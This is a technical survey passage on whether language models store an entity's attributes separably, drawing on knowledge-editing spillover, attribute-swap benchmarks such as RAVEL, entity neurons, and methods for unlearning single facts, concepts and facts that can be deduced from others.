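Spillover is the main reason to suspect that a language model stores an entity's attributes as one bundle, so that changing one disturbs the rest. If an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location also changes its color, the model may store the two together, but an edit applied at the tower's name would affect both even if the model stored them separately. Experiments that read or swap single attributes without editing any weights are more informative. They suggest that many attributes share one vector and are at least partly separable within it. Some pairs are hard to separate, and some facts may not be in that vector at all.

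### Three hypotheses

Let $x$ be the vector at the last subject token in a middle layer, and let $f_r(x)$ be the model's answer when the rest of the prompt is about relation $r$.

If the attributes form an inseparable bundle, any change to $x$ that makes $f_r$ return a chosen new answer also changes the answers for some unrelated relations. For example, any change to the vector at "Tower" that made the model place the tower in New York would also change its answer about the tower's color or builder.

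If the attributes are separable directions, $x$ still contains all of them, but each relation has its own directions in $x$ and its own components that read them. Changing $x$ along the location directions then does not affect the color.

The last hypothesis is query-dependent retrieval, in which $x$ does little more than identify the tower and weights at later positions supply "Paris".

| | Inseparable bundle | Separable directions | Query-dependent retrieval |
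|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover from an edit at the name | Unavoidable | Avoidable if the edit keeps to the right directions | Little while the vector still identifies the entity, widespread if it doesn't |
| Propagation | Other facts change, though not necessarily to the right answers | Only where relations share directions | Little, because the weights that supply the other facts stay the same |
| Several edits to one subject | They disturb each other, even with a jointly chosen value | A jointly chosen value can satisfy them all | Edits at the name have to override several lookups at once |

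A model could also mix these, with separable directions for a person's nationality and a later lookup for their spouse.

The editing results don't clearly show whether an entity's attributes form one bundle or are stored separately. Heavy spillover could mean that they form a bundle, but it could also come from a careless edit to separable directions or from an edit that damages the model's representation of the entity's identity. MEMIT-Merge succeeds in installing several facts with one joint value, which is evidence against a strict bundle. This doesn't show where the original facts were stored, because a joint value might also override several later lookups.

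### A shared address can have separate contents

The key that ROME and MEMIT use works like an address. When the relation follows the name, every fact about Messi has the same key, whatever the vector at his name contains. A shared key therefore means that the facts have the same address, but they may still be separable.

A simple linear case shows how separable contents can still produce spillover. Suppose that the model scores one answer by $a \cdot x$ and an unrelated one by $b \cdot x$, where $a$ and $b$ have length 1 and cosine similarity $c$. An edit has to raise the first score by 1. The shortest change that does so is $\delta = a$, which also raises the second score by $c$. Unless $c$ is 1 or −1, another change leaves the second score exactly where it was:

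$$\delta = \frac{a - c\,b}{1 - c^2}, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}$$

If $c$ is 0.5, this change is only 15% longer than the shortest one, but a search that rewards only the first score isn't steered toward it. ROME's objective is close to this case, since it protects the subject's other attributes only through the penalty on "is a". Some of ROME's spillover may therefore come from its objective. DiKE's results support this, because DiKE still used the subject's key but caused less spillover by choosing its vector more carefully.

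The example also shows that the difference between a bundle and separable directions is a matter of degree. At $c = 0.99$, the clean change has to be seven times as long as the shortest one. Real models aren't linear, so a change that long could easily cause other damage.

### Edits may be too strong to be informative

An edit could also disturb other attributes simply by being too strong. *Keys to Robust Edits* derives a minimum size for the change, assuming that the edited layer affects the output through a single attention layer with value matrix $W_V$:

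$$\|v_* - v_o\| > \frac{\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2}{\|(w_{t_*} - w_t)^\top W_V\|}$$

Here $v_o$ and $v_*$ are the old and new values, and $w_t$ and $w_{t_*}$ are the output vectors of the old and new answers. The old answer leads by $\epsilon_1$ before the edit, and the new one has to lead by $\epsilon_2$ afterwards. A lead of about 2.3 corresponds to a probability of 90%. The minimum size of the edit therefore grows with the old answer's probability before the edit and with the probability the new answer must reach after it. An optimized vector can be much longer than this minimum.

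Two studies found abnormal norm growth after many edits. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 XL, the norms of edited matrices grew over as many as 2,000 edits, while those of the other matrices stayed constant. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) found that after 10,000 edits, edited layers accounted for a much larger share of the total activation norm than their neighbors. Both results come from accumulated edits, so they don't establish how abnormal a single edit is.

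Nor does strength explain everything, since the size of an edit didn't predict the damage in one of Takahashi and colleagues' deepest models.

A useful control would limit the size of an edit to that of natural differences between entities. Researchers could measure the distance between the vectors for the Eiffel Tower and the Chrysler Building at the edited layer, repeat this for many pairs of landmarks, and let an edit move the tower's vector no further than the typical distance. They could then compare the limited edit's spillover with that of an ordinary edit and a random change of the same length.

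If the location changed and the color and builder stayed the same, the attributes would be separable. If the other attributes changed too, excessive strength could not be the reason. But that result would fit either a bundle or a vector that only identifies the entity, since changing the identity would also change every answer. Distinguishing these would require a second experiment on the weights that act after the name, as in dynamic weight grafting. None of the spillover measurements described so far included the size control.

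### Where an edit works and where the model stores the fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested another common inference, that if editing a layer changes a fact, the model stored the fact in that layer. They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they estimated how much each MLP layer contributed using causal tracing, Meng and colleagues' method of adding noise and restoring internal states. Then they edited the fact with ROME at nine layers, one at a time.

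At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. If the inference were right, the correlation would be positive, because edits would work best at the layers where tracing has the largest effect. The table shows how much of the variation in success each factor explained.

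| Factors in the regression | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Edited layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

This result may partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. However, the conclusion also held for two other measures, success on paraphrases and damage to neighboring facts, as well as on another dataset and in GPT-2 XL.

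Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, with four editing methods. Tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. It helped most on a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edited model had to produce the right answer from a noisy version of the subject.

They suggest that an edit can override information that other layers add, so editing a layer can change a fact that the layer doesn't store. This makes ROME's success weaker evidence of where GPT-J stored its facts. It also makes spillover weaker evidence that an entity's attributes form one bundle. If an edit changes the tower's location by overriding it, the effect on the color may depend more on the override than on how the model stored either fact.

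Hase and colleagues still consider tracing useful for finding where information is during recall, and the result doesn't show that it is wrong about this. They accept that the last subject token matters, since ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. They didn't test the edited subject's other attributes, so we can't tell from the study whether those are separable.

### Swapping one attribute between real entities

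The most direct test of whether attributes are separable replaces part of one entity's vector with the same part of another's. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such swaps. It covers five types of entities, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each: country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

To change only the continent of Paris, researchers first look for a feature, such as a small set of directions, that might encode continents. They run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at "Tokyo". Then they run it on "Paris is in the continent of", replacing the feature's value at "Paris" with the recorded one. If the feature encodes only the continent, the model should now answer "Asia", but with the same swap it should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

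The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the other entity's, and the Iso score is the share in which the remaining attributes stay the same. The final score is the average of the two. Because the new values come from real entities, the swap mostly avoids the problem of abnormal strength.

These are the final scores for Llama 2 7B, averaged over all types of entities and taken from the best layer for each method:

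| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to express a vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. DAS trains a set of directions so that swapping the values along them changes the target attribute. The multi-task version also trains them so that the swap leaves the other attributes unchanged, and it did well using 4% of the vector's dimensions.

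A method that did nothing would score about 50, since it would preserve every attribute but change none. Even the best method was therefore far from separating attributes cleanly. However, a low score can also mean that the method missed directions that exist, so these scores are closer to a minimum for how separable the attributes are.

The results for individual pairs are more informative than the average. Language and continent could be separated, but none of the five supervised methods could separate country from language or latitude from longitude. So the strict bundle hypothesis is wrong for some pairs of attributes and may be nearly right for others.

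Scores also depended on the layer. For the country feature, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16 of 32, where the final score was highest. ROME and MEMIT edit GPT-J no later than layer 8 of 28. If attributes separate at a similar depth in GPT-J, both methods edit the model before the separation is complete, which could add to their spillover. Nobody has shown this directly, and the two models may differ.

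Later work mostly supports the view that an entity's attributes are partly separable. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate information inside models, includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities. It found that these attributes can generally be located and separated, although the evidence was weaker in Llama 3. Swapping the whole vector failed completely to separate them, as expected.

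Sparse autoencoders have also scored higher since the first test. *SAEBench* (2025) trains a mask that selects which of an autoencoder's features to copy from Tokyo to Paris. On this kind of test, one autoencoder in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) scored 0.717 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for isolation. The original autoencoder's 48.6% came from a different model and a different way of choosing features, so the difference in scores doesn't measure progress in autoencoders alone.

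### Components that read single attributes

If attributes are separate directions, something in the model has to read the right one for each question. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a simple formula could stand in for this step. For each relation, they approximated everything GPT-J does between the subject's vector $s$ and the final vector that produces the answer by

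$$\text{LRE}_r(s) = \beta W_r s + b_r$$

The matrix $W_r$ is the derivative of the final vector with respect to $s$, averaged over eight examples, $b_r$ is an average offset, and $\beta$ corrects for underestimated changes. If the formula works on new subjects, the model decodes that relation almost linearly.

They tested 47 relations, including facts such as which instrument a musician plays and common knowledge such as the color of a banana. For almost half of the relations, the formula gave the same answer as GPT-J in more than 60% of cases. It failed badly for others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Relations whose answers are names of people or companies were generally the hardest. The model may store those facts in a non-linear form, or it may look them up later.

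The formula also works in reverse. To make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar, Hernandez and colleagues took the final vector $o'$ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and changed Davis's vector by

$$\Delta s = W_r^{-1}(o' - o)$$

where $o$ is Davis's own final vector. (In practice they used an approximate inverse.) For the relations they examined layer by layer, this worked about as well as replacing Davis's whole vector with that of Stevens. So the directions that the formula identifies do affect the model's answers. But Hernandez and colleagues didn't report whether Davis's birthplace or other attributes survived the change, which is the question that matters for a bundle. Two relations can each have a linear reader while the readers overlap.

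Chughtai and colleagues examined the components that read out an entity's attributes. They split each attention head's direct effect on each possible answer into a part from the subject's tokens and a part from the relation's tokens. They call a head a subject head if the first part is more than ten times the second, and a relation head if the reverse is true. Mixed heads draw on both, and MLPs at the last position promote many possible answers to the relation.

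Some subject heads are very narrow. One promotes basketball for basketball players but doesn't promote other sports for other people, which fits well with the idea that attributes lie in separable directions. Another head promotes several correlated facts about a country, including its currency and cities, so changing the part of the vector that this head reads could affect several answers.

Subject heads promote an entity's attributes whatever the question is, which suggests one way that editing one fact could affect others. If an edit adds a strong New York component to the vector at "Tower", a head that extracts locations can promote "New York" even when the prompt is about color. This could happen even if the model stores location and color separately. The evidence for subject heads comes from a small, handwritten set of prompts, mostly in one model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the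 method measures only direct effects on the output.

### Single neurons that act as addresses

Studies of single neurons give some of the clearest evidence for a shared address. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity. They ran models on prompts about different attributes of the same entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". Then they ranked every neuron at the last token of the name by

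$$S = \frac{(\text{mean activation})^2}{\text{standard deviation of activation}}$$

after adjusting for each neuron's usual activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 99% of 200 well-known entities.

Multiplying the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 cut a normalized measure of the model's recall about him from 1.0 to 0.123. Recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons had a similarly selective effect.

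Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in each question with "X", gave "X" the average vector of many entities, and switched on the named entity's neuron. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name. The right answer was among the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of them, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's neuron instead. An entity's neuron usually also responded to misspellings, acronyms and translations of the entity's name.

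A single neuron can give access to several facts about an entity, so suppressing it can make them all unavailable. The facts may still be separable, because losing that shared access would make them all unavailable even if the model stored each one separately.

Abnormal strength is a concern here too, because a factor of −3 reverses the neuron's normal effect, and in the second experiment Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity from values of up to 200. The causal evidence was also much weaker outside the Qwen family. Some addresses aren't unique, since Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid had the same top neuron, as did Japan and the Empire of Japan.

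### Facts at the name or only an identity

Evidence about the order of steps in recall doesn't settle whether the name's vector contains facts about the entity or only identifies it. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied internal states between prompts in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Some prompts called for facts, such as capitals, and others for grammatical forms, such as past tenses.

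Agarwal copied the last position's state from a prompt about Japan's language into one about France's capital. When the state was copied at the middle layers, the model often answered "French", because the state contained the relation (language) but not yet the entity (Japan). In Llama 3 8B, the copied state began to determine the relation at around layer 10 and the entity at around layer 20. In the early layers, copying the state at the entity's own token changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the last position's state almost never did.

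The early copies don't show that the knowledge was already there, although Agarwal describes the delay as one of "routing" and not of knowledge. Replacing France's vector with Japan's should yield "Tokyo" whether the vector contains the capital or only identifies Japan, with later weights supplying the capital. The copies worked even in the earliest layers, where Geva and colleagues found few attributes, so a model needs only the country's identity at that point.

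RAVEL's partial swaps are better evidence that the vector holds more than the entity's identity by the middle layers. If the vectors for Paris and Tokyo were just labels for a later lookup, replacing part of Paris's vector with part of Tokyo's shouldn't reliably change its continent to Asia and leave its language French. The label could have a part for the continent, but then the vector would already contain that attribute.

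In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that models store entities and relations separately. They traced 1,207 facts by adding noise to the relation instead of the subject. The important components were mainly higher MLP layers and attention in the middle and upper layers, whereas tracing from the subject had pointed to lower MLP layers. As with the tracing behind RETS, this design would favor later components even if the fact were stored at the subject's name.

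Wei and colleagues also edited facts from either the entity side or the relation side, then tested each edit from both sides. In GPT-J, ROME edits made from the entity side succeeded in 99.99% of entity tests and 91.37% of relation tests. Edits made from the relation side succeeded in 100% of relation tests but only 30.95% of entity tests. The researchers had expected the two kinds of edit to be equivalent, since both concern the same triple.

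This is good evidence that an edit's effect depends on which part of a fact it is keyed to, but weaker evidence about how the model stores facts, because the two edits would have different keys no matter what the model stored. Hase and colleagues found that an edit can succeed where tracing finds little of the original fact, which is another reason to be cautious about inferring storage from edits.

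### Nearness in the vector is not entailment

The linear formula also helps explain how one edit can spread too far and still fail to propagate. If an edit adds $\delta$ to the entity's vector, the score of an answer $o$ for another relation $r'$ changes by about

$$\Delta = \beta\, w_o^\top W_{r'}\,\delta$$

where $w_o$ is the output vector for that answer. The result depends on how the relation's reader responds to $\delta$. Nothing in it represents whether the new answer follows logically from the edit.

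Suppose, with invented numbers, that an edit adds 10 units of New York to the vector at "Tower". For each unit, the reader for color gives "New York" 0.3 points, and the reader for country gives "the United States" 0.1 points.

| Relation | Old answer and its score | Rival answer's score after the edit | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color | Brown, 2.0 | New York, 3.0 | New York |
| Country | France, 2.5 | The United States, 1.0 | France |

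The same vector changes the color, which should have stayed the same, but not the country, which should have changed. An edit strength of just over 25 units would correct the country, but at that strength "New York" would score more than 7.5 as a color. Strong edits can therefore look like evidence that the attributes form one bundle, while their failure to propagate can look like evidence that they don't.

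Edits to GPT-2 show a similar pattern between entities. In the LessWrong post *But is it really in Rome* (2022), Thibodeau edited the fact that cheese comes from milk, replacing milk with something else. The edit had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese. But edits to individual cheeses lowered the probability of "milk" for the others, although changing a fact about cheddar implies nothing about feta. Thibodeau warns that the results varied with the prompt. The results fit the idea that an edit also affects other subjects with similar keys.

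Relations can also overlap for reasons unrelated to logic. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* found that two relations with little in common may depend on some of the same neurons, so switching off those neurons harms both. In RAVEL, latitude and longitude were hard to separate although neither determines the other. They do have the same kind of answer, a number of degrees.

RAVEL's scoring also shows that separating attributes perfectly wouldn't make edits propagate correctly. A swap scores well if it puts Paris in Japan but leaves it in Europe, because the benchmark counts the continent as another attribute to protect. But a city's country determines its continent, so a model that treated Paris as a Japanese city should place it in Asia. An edit that isolates the country more cleanly is more certain to leave Paris in Europe, unless someone edits the continent as well.

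## Removing one fact about an entity

Someone may want to remove one fact about a person from a model, such as a former employer or a family relationship, without changing the model's other facts about them. The swaps in RAVEL suggest that this is feasible for some attributes and hard for others. Researchers call removing knowledge from a trained model unlearning, but little of their work focuses on a single fact about an entity. Most methods are designed to remove either a long list of question-and-answer pairs or everything about a person or topic.

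### One attribute or the whole entity

*Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) defines entity-level unlearning as removing an entire entity from a model. The main difficulty is that nobody can list everything a model has learned about a real person, so the paper used fictitious authors introduced through fine-tuning. *Opt-Out* (2024) used real entities instead. Its dataset covers 20 of the most viewed subjects on Wikipedia, with 15,651 samples to forget and 90,954 to retain. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that many methods mostly remove the facts listed for removal rather than the whole entity.

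Removing one attribute has the opposite difficulty. The target is easy to specify, but everything else about the entity has to survive. The three hypotheses about storage make different predictions for the two tasks:

| | Removing the whole entity | Removing one attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Inseparable bundle | Damaging the shared representation removes everything | Other attributes disappear too |
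| Separable directions | Each attribute's directions have to go | Possible if the change keeps to the right directions |
| Query-dependent retrieval | Damaging the entity's identity blocks access, but the facts stay in later weights | The change has to reach the later weights that supply the fact |

Blocking a model's recall of a whole entity may be easier than removing one fact about it, since reversing one neuron blocked most recall about Barack Obama. But the facts may still have been in the weights.

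*Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting* (2026) relies on separable directions to remove one attribute from models that process both images and text. It compares questions about the target attribute with other questions about the same person, then weakens a small set of directions that vary mainly with the target. The weights don't change, so the fact remains in them and is suppressed only while this step is running.

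### Turning an edit into a deletion

An editing method can delete a fact by replacing its object with a refusal, such as "I don't know". It can also lower the old object's probability without choosing a replacement.

The second option needs a way to stop. Let $p$ be the old object's probability and $z$ its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by minimizing $\log p$. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo, Syed and colleagues minimize $-\log(1-p)$ instead. The two losses push the score down with different force:

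$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\log p = 1-p, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z}\left[-\log(1-p)\right] = p$$

Once $p$ has fallen to 1%, gradient ascent still updates the model at 99% of its full strength, while the other loss barely changes it. Gradient ascent therefore keeps changing the model long after the fact is gone, which helps explain why it often ruins models.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, tested the first option. They made models refuse 40 of 217 questions about world knowledge and used other questions from the set to check whether the models kept their other knowledge. They scored responses by the percentage of the right answer's words they contained. Before removal, Llama 2 7B scored 82 and Mistral 7B scored 86.

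| Method | Llama 2, removed facts | Llama 2, other facts | Mistral, removed facts | Mistral, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on facts to keep | 30 | 62 | 0 | 52 |
| ROME | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 28 | 76 | 5 | 13 |
| AlphaEdit | 8 | 69 | 26 | 66 |

Gradient ascent and ROME removed the facts by ruining the model. AlphaEdit did well in both Llama 2 and Mistral, but WISE destroyed most other knowledge in Mistral. Li and colleagues write that AlphaEdit and WISE work consistently across all settings, which overstates the results. A second dataset used invented contracts that the models had learned in fine-tuning. On it, AlphaEdit lowered the score on facts the models were supposed to keep from 100 to 25 in Llama 2 and to 12 in Mistral.

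ROME and MEMIT did much better when each edit covered several questions, which is possible because the same refusal can replace many facts. Li and colleagues calculated a model's score by subtracting its score on removed facts from its score on other facts and adding 1. A perfect removal scores 2, and an unchanged or ruined model scores about 1. When 80 facts were removed from Llama 2 with five questions per edit, ROME scored 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, about the same as AlphaEdit's 1.64.

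None of these tests shows whether a refusal spreads to the entity's other attributes. There is reason to expect that it would, because "I don't know" is a possible answer to any question, while "New York" is an odd answer to a question about color. A model edited at the name to refuse one question about a person could therefore start refusing every question about that person.

### Removing a fact where the model looks it up

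Guo and colleagues asked whether the choice of which weights to edit affects how thoroughly a model forgets. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B on a dataset of 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports.

To find where the models look up an athlete's sport, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sport from the vectors at each layer. Accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma 7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two models, so they treated the MLPs in these layers as the ones that look up the sport. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this approach, so there they first identified the attention heads and MLPs that directly affect the answer's score, and then the earlier MLPs that most affect the score through those components.

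Causal tracing and similar methods rank components only by their effect on the final answer. In Gemma 7B, they mostly selected later MLPs. A later component can have a large effect just by passing on a fact that earlier layers supplied. Changing that component may stop the fact from appearing in one kind of answer but leave it available for others.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained only the chosen components of the model to make it forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy in percent. MMLU tests general knowledge.

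| Trained components | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

In a multiple-choice format, the model still gave the right sport for 84.9% of the players after training the components chosen by causal tracing, but for only 11.0% after training the lookup MLPs. This is strong evidence that the choice of components matters. But training the whole model worked nearly as well as training the lookup MLPs, so the main lesson may be to avoid training only the late layers. The 11.0% is also below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so the model may have learned to avoid the answer "basketball" rather than forgotten the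 players' sport.

In another experiment, they edited the model to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, retrained it on the right answers for half of them and tested it on the rest. The model regained about 20% of the lost accuracy after edits to the lookup MLPs, compared with up to 63% after edits chosen by causal tracing. Training the whole model, or even random components, was again competitive. On CounterFact, no choice of components led to more than 7% recovery, so the test couldn't distinguish between them. People can sometimes recover facts that a model seemed to have lost, but Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests of this teach the model the facts again.

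Guo and colleagues checked for side effects on other athletes, on similar facts about other subjects in CounterFact, and on general knowledge, but not on other facts about the same athletes, such as where they were born. On the enrichment account, training the early MLPs to drop the sport could easily affect those facts too. The study therefore shows that changing lookup layers can remove a fact more thoroughly, but not that it removes only that fact.

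### Removing a concept through its features

Deleting facts one at a time is a poor way to remove a whole topic. To make a model forget uranium, someone would have to list every kind of fact the model knows about it. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with PISCES, a method that removes features from the MLP weights.

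PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to express each column $v_j$ of an MLP's second matrix as a sum of feature directions $w_f$ with strengths $m_{j,f}$. The researchers select features whose associated words mostly concern the topic, such as Harry Potter. Where such a feature is strong, PISCES reverses it:

$$v_j \approx \sum_f m_{j,f}\, w_f, \qquad m_{j,f} \;\to\; -\mu\, \hat m_f \quad \text{if } m_{j,f} \geq \tau\, \hat m_f$$

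Here $\hat m_f$ is the feature's greatest strength in any column, $\tau$ determines how many columns change, and $\mu$ sets the size of the change. PISCES then rebuilds the columns and puts them back in the model.

The table shows averages over eleven concepts, as percentages of the unedited model's scores. RMU is a fine-tuning method that acts on internal vectors. For the last column, the researchers trained the model further on text that was about the concept but didn't contain the test answers.

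| Model and method | Concept | Similar topics | MMLU | Concept after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
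| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES removed concepts with much less damage than the two editing methods. In Llama, its results barely differed from RMU's before further training, but much less of the concept came back afterward with PISCES. In Gemma, about as much of the concept came back after further training with MEMIT as with PISCES, but MEMIT had damaged the model so much overall that this may not reflect deeper removal.

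PISCES worked best on concepts for which the autoencoder had clear features, such as golf and baseball, and less well on uranium. Removing one attribute would require a similarly clear feature for that attribute, which the RAVEL results suggest may not always exist.

### When other facts imply the deleted one

Suppose a model knows that A and B are siblings and that M is their mother. Deleting the sibling fact achieves little, because anyone who asks the model for each person's mother can infer the deleted fact. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call a removal deep only if the remaining facts don't imply the deleted one.

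Let $K$ be the set of facts the model knows, $R$ a set of logical rules, and $U$ the set of facts that a method removes. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ contains everything that follows from $K$ by repeated use of the rules. Removal of a fact $k$ is deep if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R)$$

A deletion set is minimal if leaving out any of its facts would make the target deducible again. There can be several minimal sets, and they can differ in size. In the sibling example, assume that two people with the same mother or the same father are siblings, and that a parent's spouse is the other parent. The smallest sets depend on what else the model knows:

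| What the model knows besides the sibling fact | Smallest sets to delete | Extra facts lost |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the mother M | The sibling fact and either person's mother | 1 |
| Both also have the father F | The sibling fact, either person's mother and either person's father | 2 |
| M and F are also married | The sibling fact and both parents of A, or both parents of B | 2 |

The marriage can make a deleted fact recoverable. If someone deletes the facts that A's mother is M and B's father is F, the model still stores that A's father is F, B's mother is M, and F is married to M. Together, these imply that A's mother is M, and therefore that A and B are siblings.

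The example also shows that two reasonable requests can conflict. No method can remove the sibling fact deeply and keep all four facts about the parents, however the model stores them, even if it uses separable directions. Someone has to decide whether to remove the facts about A's parents or B's, even if the request was only about A.

If a model can still name the mothers of both A and B, a person can ask about each and work out that A and B are siblings. That is enough to compromise privacy, even if the model never states the relationship itself. The tests of propagation showed that models often fail to combine facts, but this would be a good reason to relax the standard only if the sole concern were how the model answers direct questions.

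Wu and colleagues built a dataset of 100 fictitious people, with 400 family facts, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models on it and tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. For some, deep removal required deleting more than ten facts. They scored each attempt against whichever minimal set $U^*$ it covered best:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{|(K \setminus U^*) \setminus U|}{|K \setminus U^*|}$$

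Recall is the share of the minimal set that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that remained. The table gives accuracy, in percent, when recall was at least 80%. The task vector method trains the model on the target fact, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers the probability of the old answer relative to the original model.

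| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 66 | 53 | 56 |
| Phi-1.5 | 62 | 41 | 56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 77 | 69 | 64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72 | 74 | 63 |

Every method lost more than a fifth of the other facts when removing one fact to this standard, and a fourth method did far worse. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much damage, so the damage came mainly from removing the supporting facts.

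Recall can be misleading because it gives partial credit. In the simplest case above, a method that deletes only the sibling fact has removed one of the two facts it needed to remove, so it scores 50%, even though the target can still be deduced. Even a recall of 80% doesn't guarantee that a removal is deep. Some minimal sets may also be larger than they need to be, because two of the rules, as printed, count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law as a child.

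Biographical facts such as birthplaces and jobs survived better than family facts. When gradient ascent reached 80% recall in the two Llama models, more than 80% of biographical facts survived, but only about 60% of family facts did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to family facts being more similar to the target fact. They don't separate the results by person, so it's unclear whether the models were more likely to lose the job of the person in the target fact than a stranger's job.

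*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests six forms of inference, including the rule that whatever is true of someone under one name is true under another.

### Choosing which supporting facts to delete

A model may be sure of some supporting facts and barely know others. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore represents a model's knowledge as a graph with a confidence level for each fact. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, use such confidence levels to decide what to delete. They search for chains of facts that connect the target's subject and object, have a language model check which chains support the target, and choose the cheapest set that breaks them all:

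$$C^* = \arg\min_C \sum_{t \in C} u(t) \quad \text{such that } C \text{ contains a fact from every chain}$$

The penalty $u(t)$ for deleting a fact $t$ is the model's confidence in that fact. If the model were 90% sure who A's mother is and 60% sure who B's mother is, the method would delete the fact about B's mother. This limits the loss of facts the model is confident in, but the choice doesn't depend on whose information the request was about.

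The test used 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, such as that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings. These were chosen for having the most supporting chains, which makes the test harder than usual. The table shows results for NPO combined with training on facts to keep. For each model, the first score measures how much the supporting chains weakened, and the second is the share of answers to nearby questions that stayed the same.

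| Facts removed | Qwen3.5-27B, chains weakened | Nearby answers kept | Gemma 4 31B, chains weakened | Nearby answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 55.5 | 94.8 | 38.7 | 92.6 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 94.7 | 61.3 | 99.9 | 19.6 |
| Target and cheapest set | 88.3 | 89.1 | 58.3 | 84.4 |

In Qwen, deleting a minimal set of supporting facts worked almost as well as deleting all of them and did much less damage. That result came from the most favorable of five training methods. With the other four, the model kept only 75% to 78% of its answers about nearby facts. In Gemma, deleting the minimal set avoided most of the damage but made the removal much less effective.

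Removing only the target weakened the supporting chains by about 80% with the other four methods in Qwen. A method that accidentally damages facts about the parents can therefore appear to remove sibling facts deeply. The chain score also can't distinguish removal from general failure. When Wang and colleagues used gradient ascent to delete all supporting facts from Gemma, the method got a perfect chain score of 100, but the model lost all the nearby answers and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

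### Testing the entity's other facts

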